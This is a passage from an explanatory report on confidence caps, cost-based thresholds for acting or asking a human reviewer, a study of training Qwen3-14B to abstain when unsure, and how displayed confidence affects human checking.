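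ONR's guidance makes a similar distinction. An operator claiming a failure probability has to support it with 95% to 99% confidence, but a calculation of the whole plant's risk normally uses a best estimate, which is as likely to be too high as too low. After 46,000 tests without a failure, the cautious figure is 10⁻⁴ and the best estimate is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Using the cautious figure for every component would make the plant look more dangerous than it is, and could hide which components contribute most of the risk.

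Designers should store the original value as log odds to avoid rounding. They may also need to restrict who can see it, because it can leak training data. American forensic laboratories already keep the uncapped likelihood ratio in the case file.

### Thresholds from costs

If an action gains G when the system is right and loses L when it is wrong, and doing nothing costs nothing, the action is worthwhile when

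pG > (1 − p)L

p > L/(G + L)

The confidence threshold for acting is 0.9 when the possible loss is nine times the gain, and 0.99 when it is 99 times the gain. Capping confidence at 0.99 therefore blocks every action with a possible loss at least 99 times its gain, even if the system has excellent grounds for acting.

The alternative is often to ask a person. If a review costs £2 and always finds the right answer, the program should ask for one whenever (1 − p) × L is more than £2.

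| Loss from a mistake | Confidence needed to skip the review |
|---|---|
| £50 | 0.96 |
| £1,000 | 0.998 |
| £10,000 | 0.9998 |

With a cap at 0.99, the program would ask a person to review every decision that could lose more than £200. That may be sensible for a classifier with a short test record, but the designer should choose it deliberately. In general, the margin ε must be smaller than the cost of a review divided by the largest loss the program is allowed to risk without one.

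In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested thresholds of this kind on Qwen3-14B, an open language model. With a threshold τ, a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and "I don't know" scores 0. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, the expected score for answering is p − τ, so the model should answer only when p is above τ. At τ = 0.85, one wrong answer cancels the gain from between five and six right ones.

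They compared two ways of estimating p. In the first, they asked the original model whether its proposed answer was true and calibrated the result. In the second, they used a copy of the model that they had trained to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The table gives the average results per 1,000 trivia questions, at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

| Source of the confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined |
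|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, calibrated | 156 | 46 | 798 |
| Trained copy | 264 | 45 | 691 |

The trained copy allowed 108 more right answers with almost the same number of mistakes, because it told right and wrong answers apart more accurately.

The method did not transfer well to a second collection of questions. With the calibration unchanged, the trained copy scored better than the original model but worse than a system that declined every question. A threshold based on costs works only if the probabilities are calibrated for the questions people ask. Someone who can check a fixed number of answers needs only a good ranking of them.

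### Abstaining, and the person who takes over

Abstention lets the receiver distinguish a missing estimate from a middling confidence. Without it, a system may report 0.5 both for the toss of a coin known to be fair and for a photograph it cannot read, though taking another photograph would help only in the second case. If the system can signal "no usable estimate" separately, the receiver can request better evidence, switch to another process or stop safely. It can also keep the made-up 0.5 out of later calculations.

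If a person reviews the case, the displayed confidence can affect how carefully they check it. People give certainty special weight. In experiments that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 80% of participants preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. This suggests that changing "100%" to "99%" could make people noticeably more careful, but the experiments were about gambles, and people may read a machine's report differently. A person who sees "99%" on every screen may also come to read it as "certain".

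Adelard warns that operators may stop checking an AI system that is usually right, and that a human supervisor helps only if they can recognise a mistake in time to correct it. In the camera example, an operator who sees only "at least 99%" is unlikely to recognise one. If the operator also saw the photograph beside a reference picture of the part, they could compare the two.
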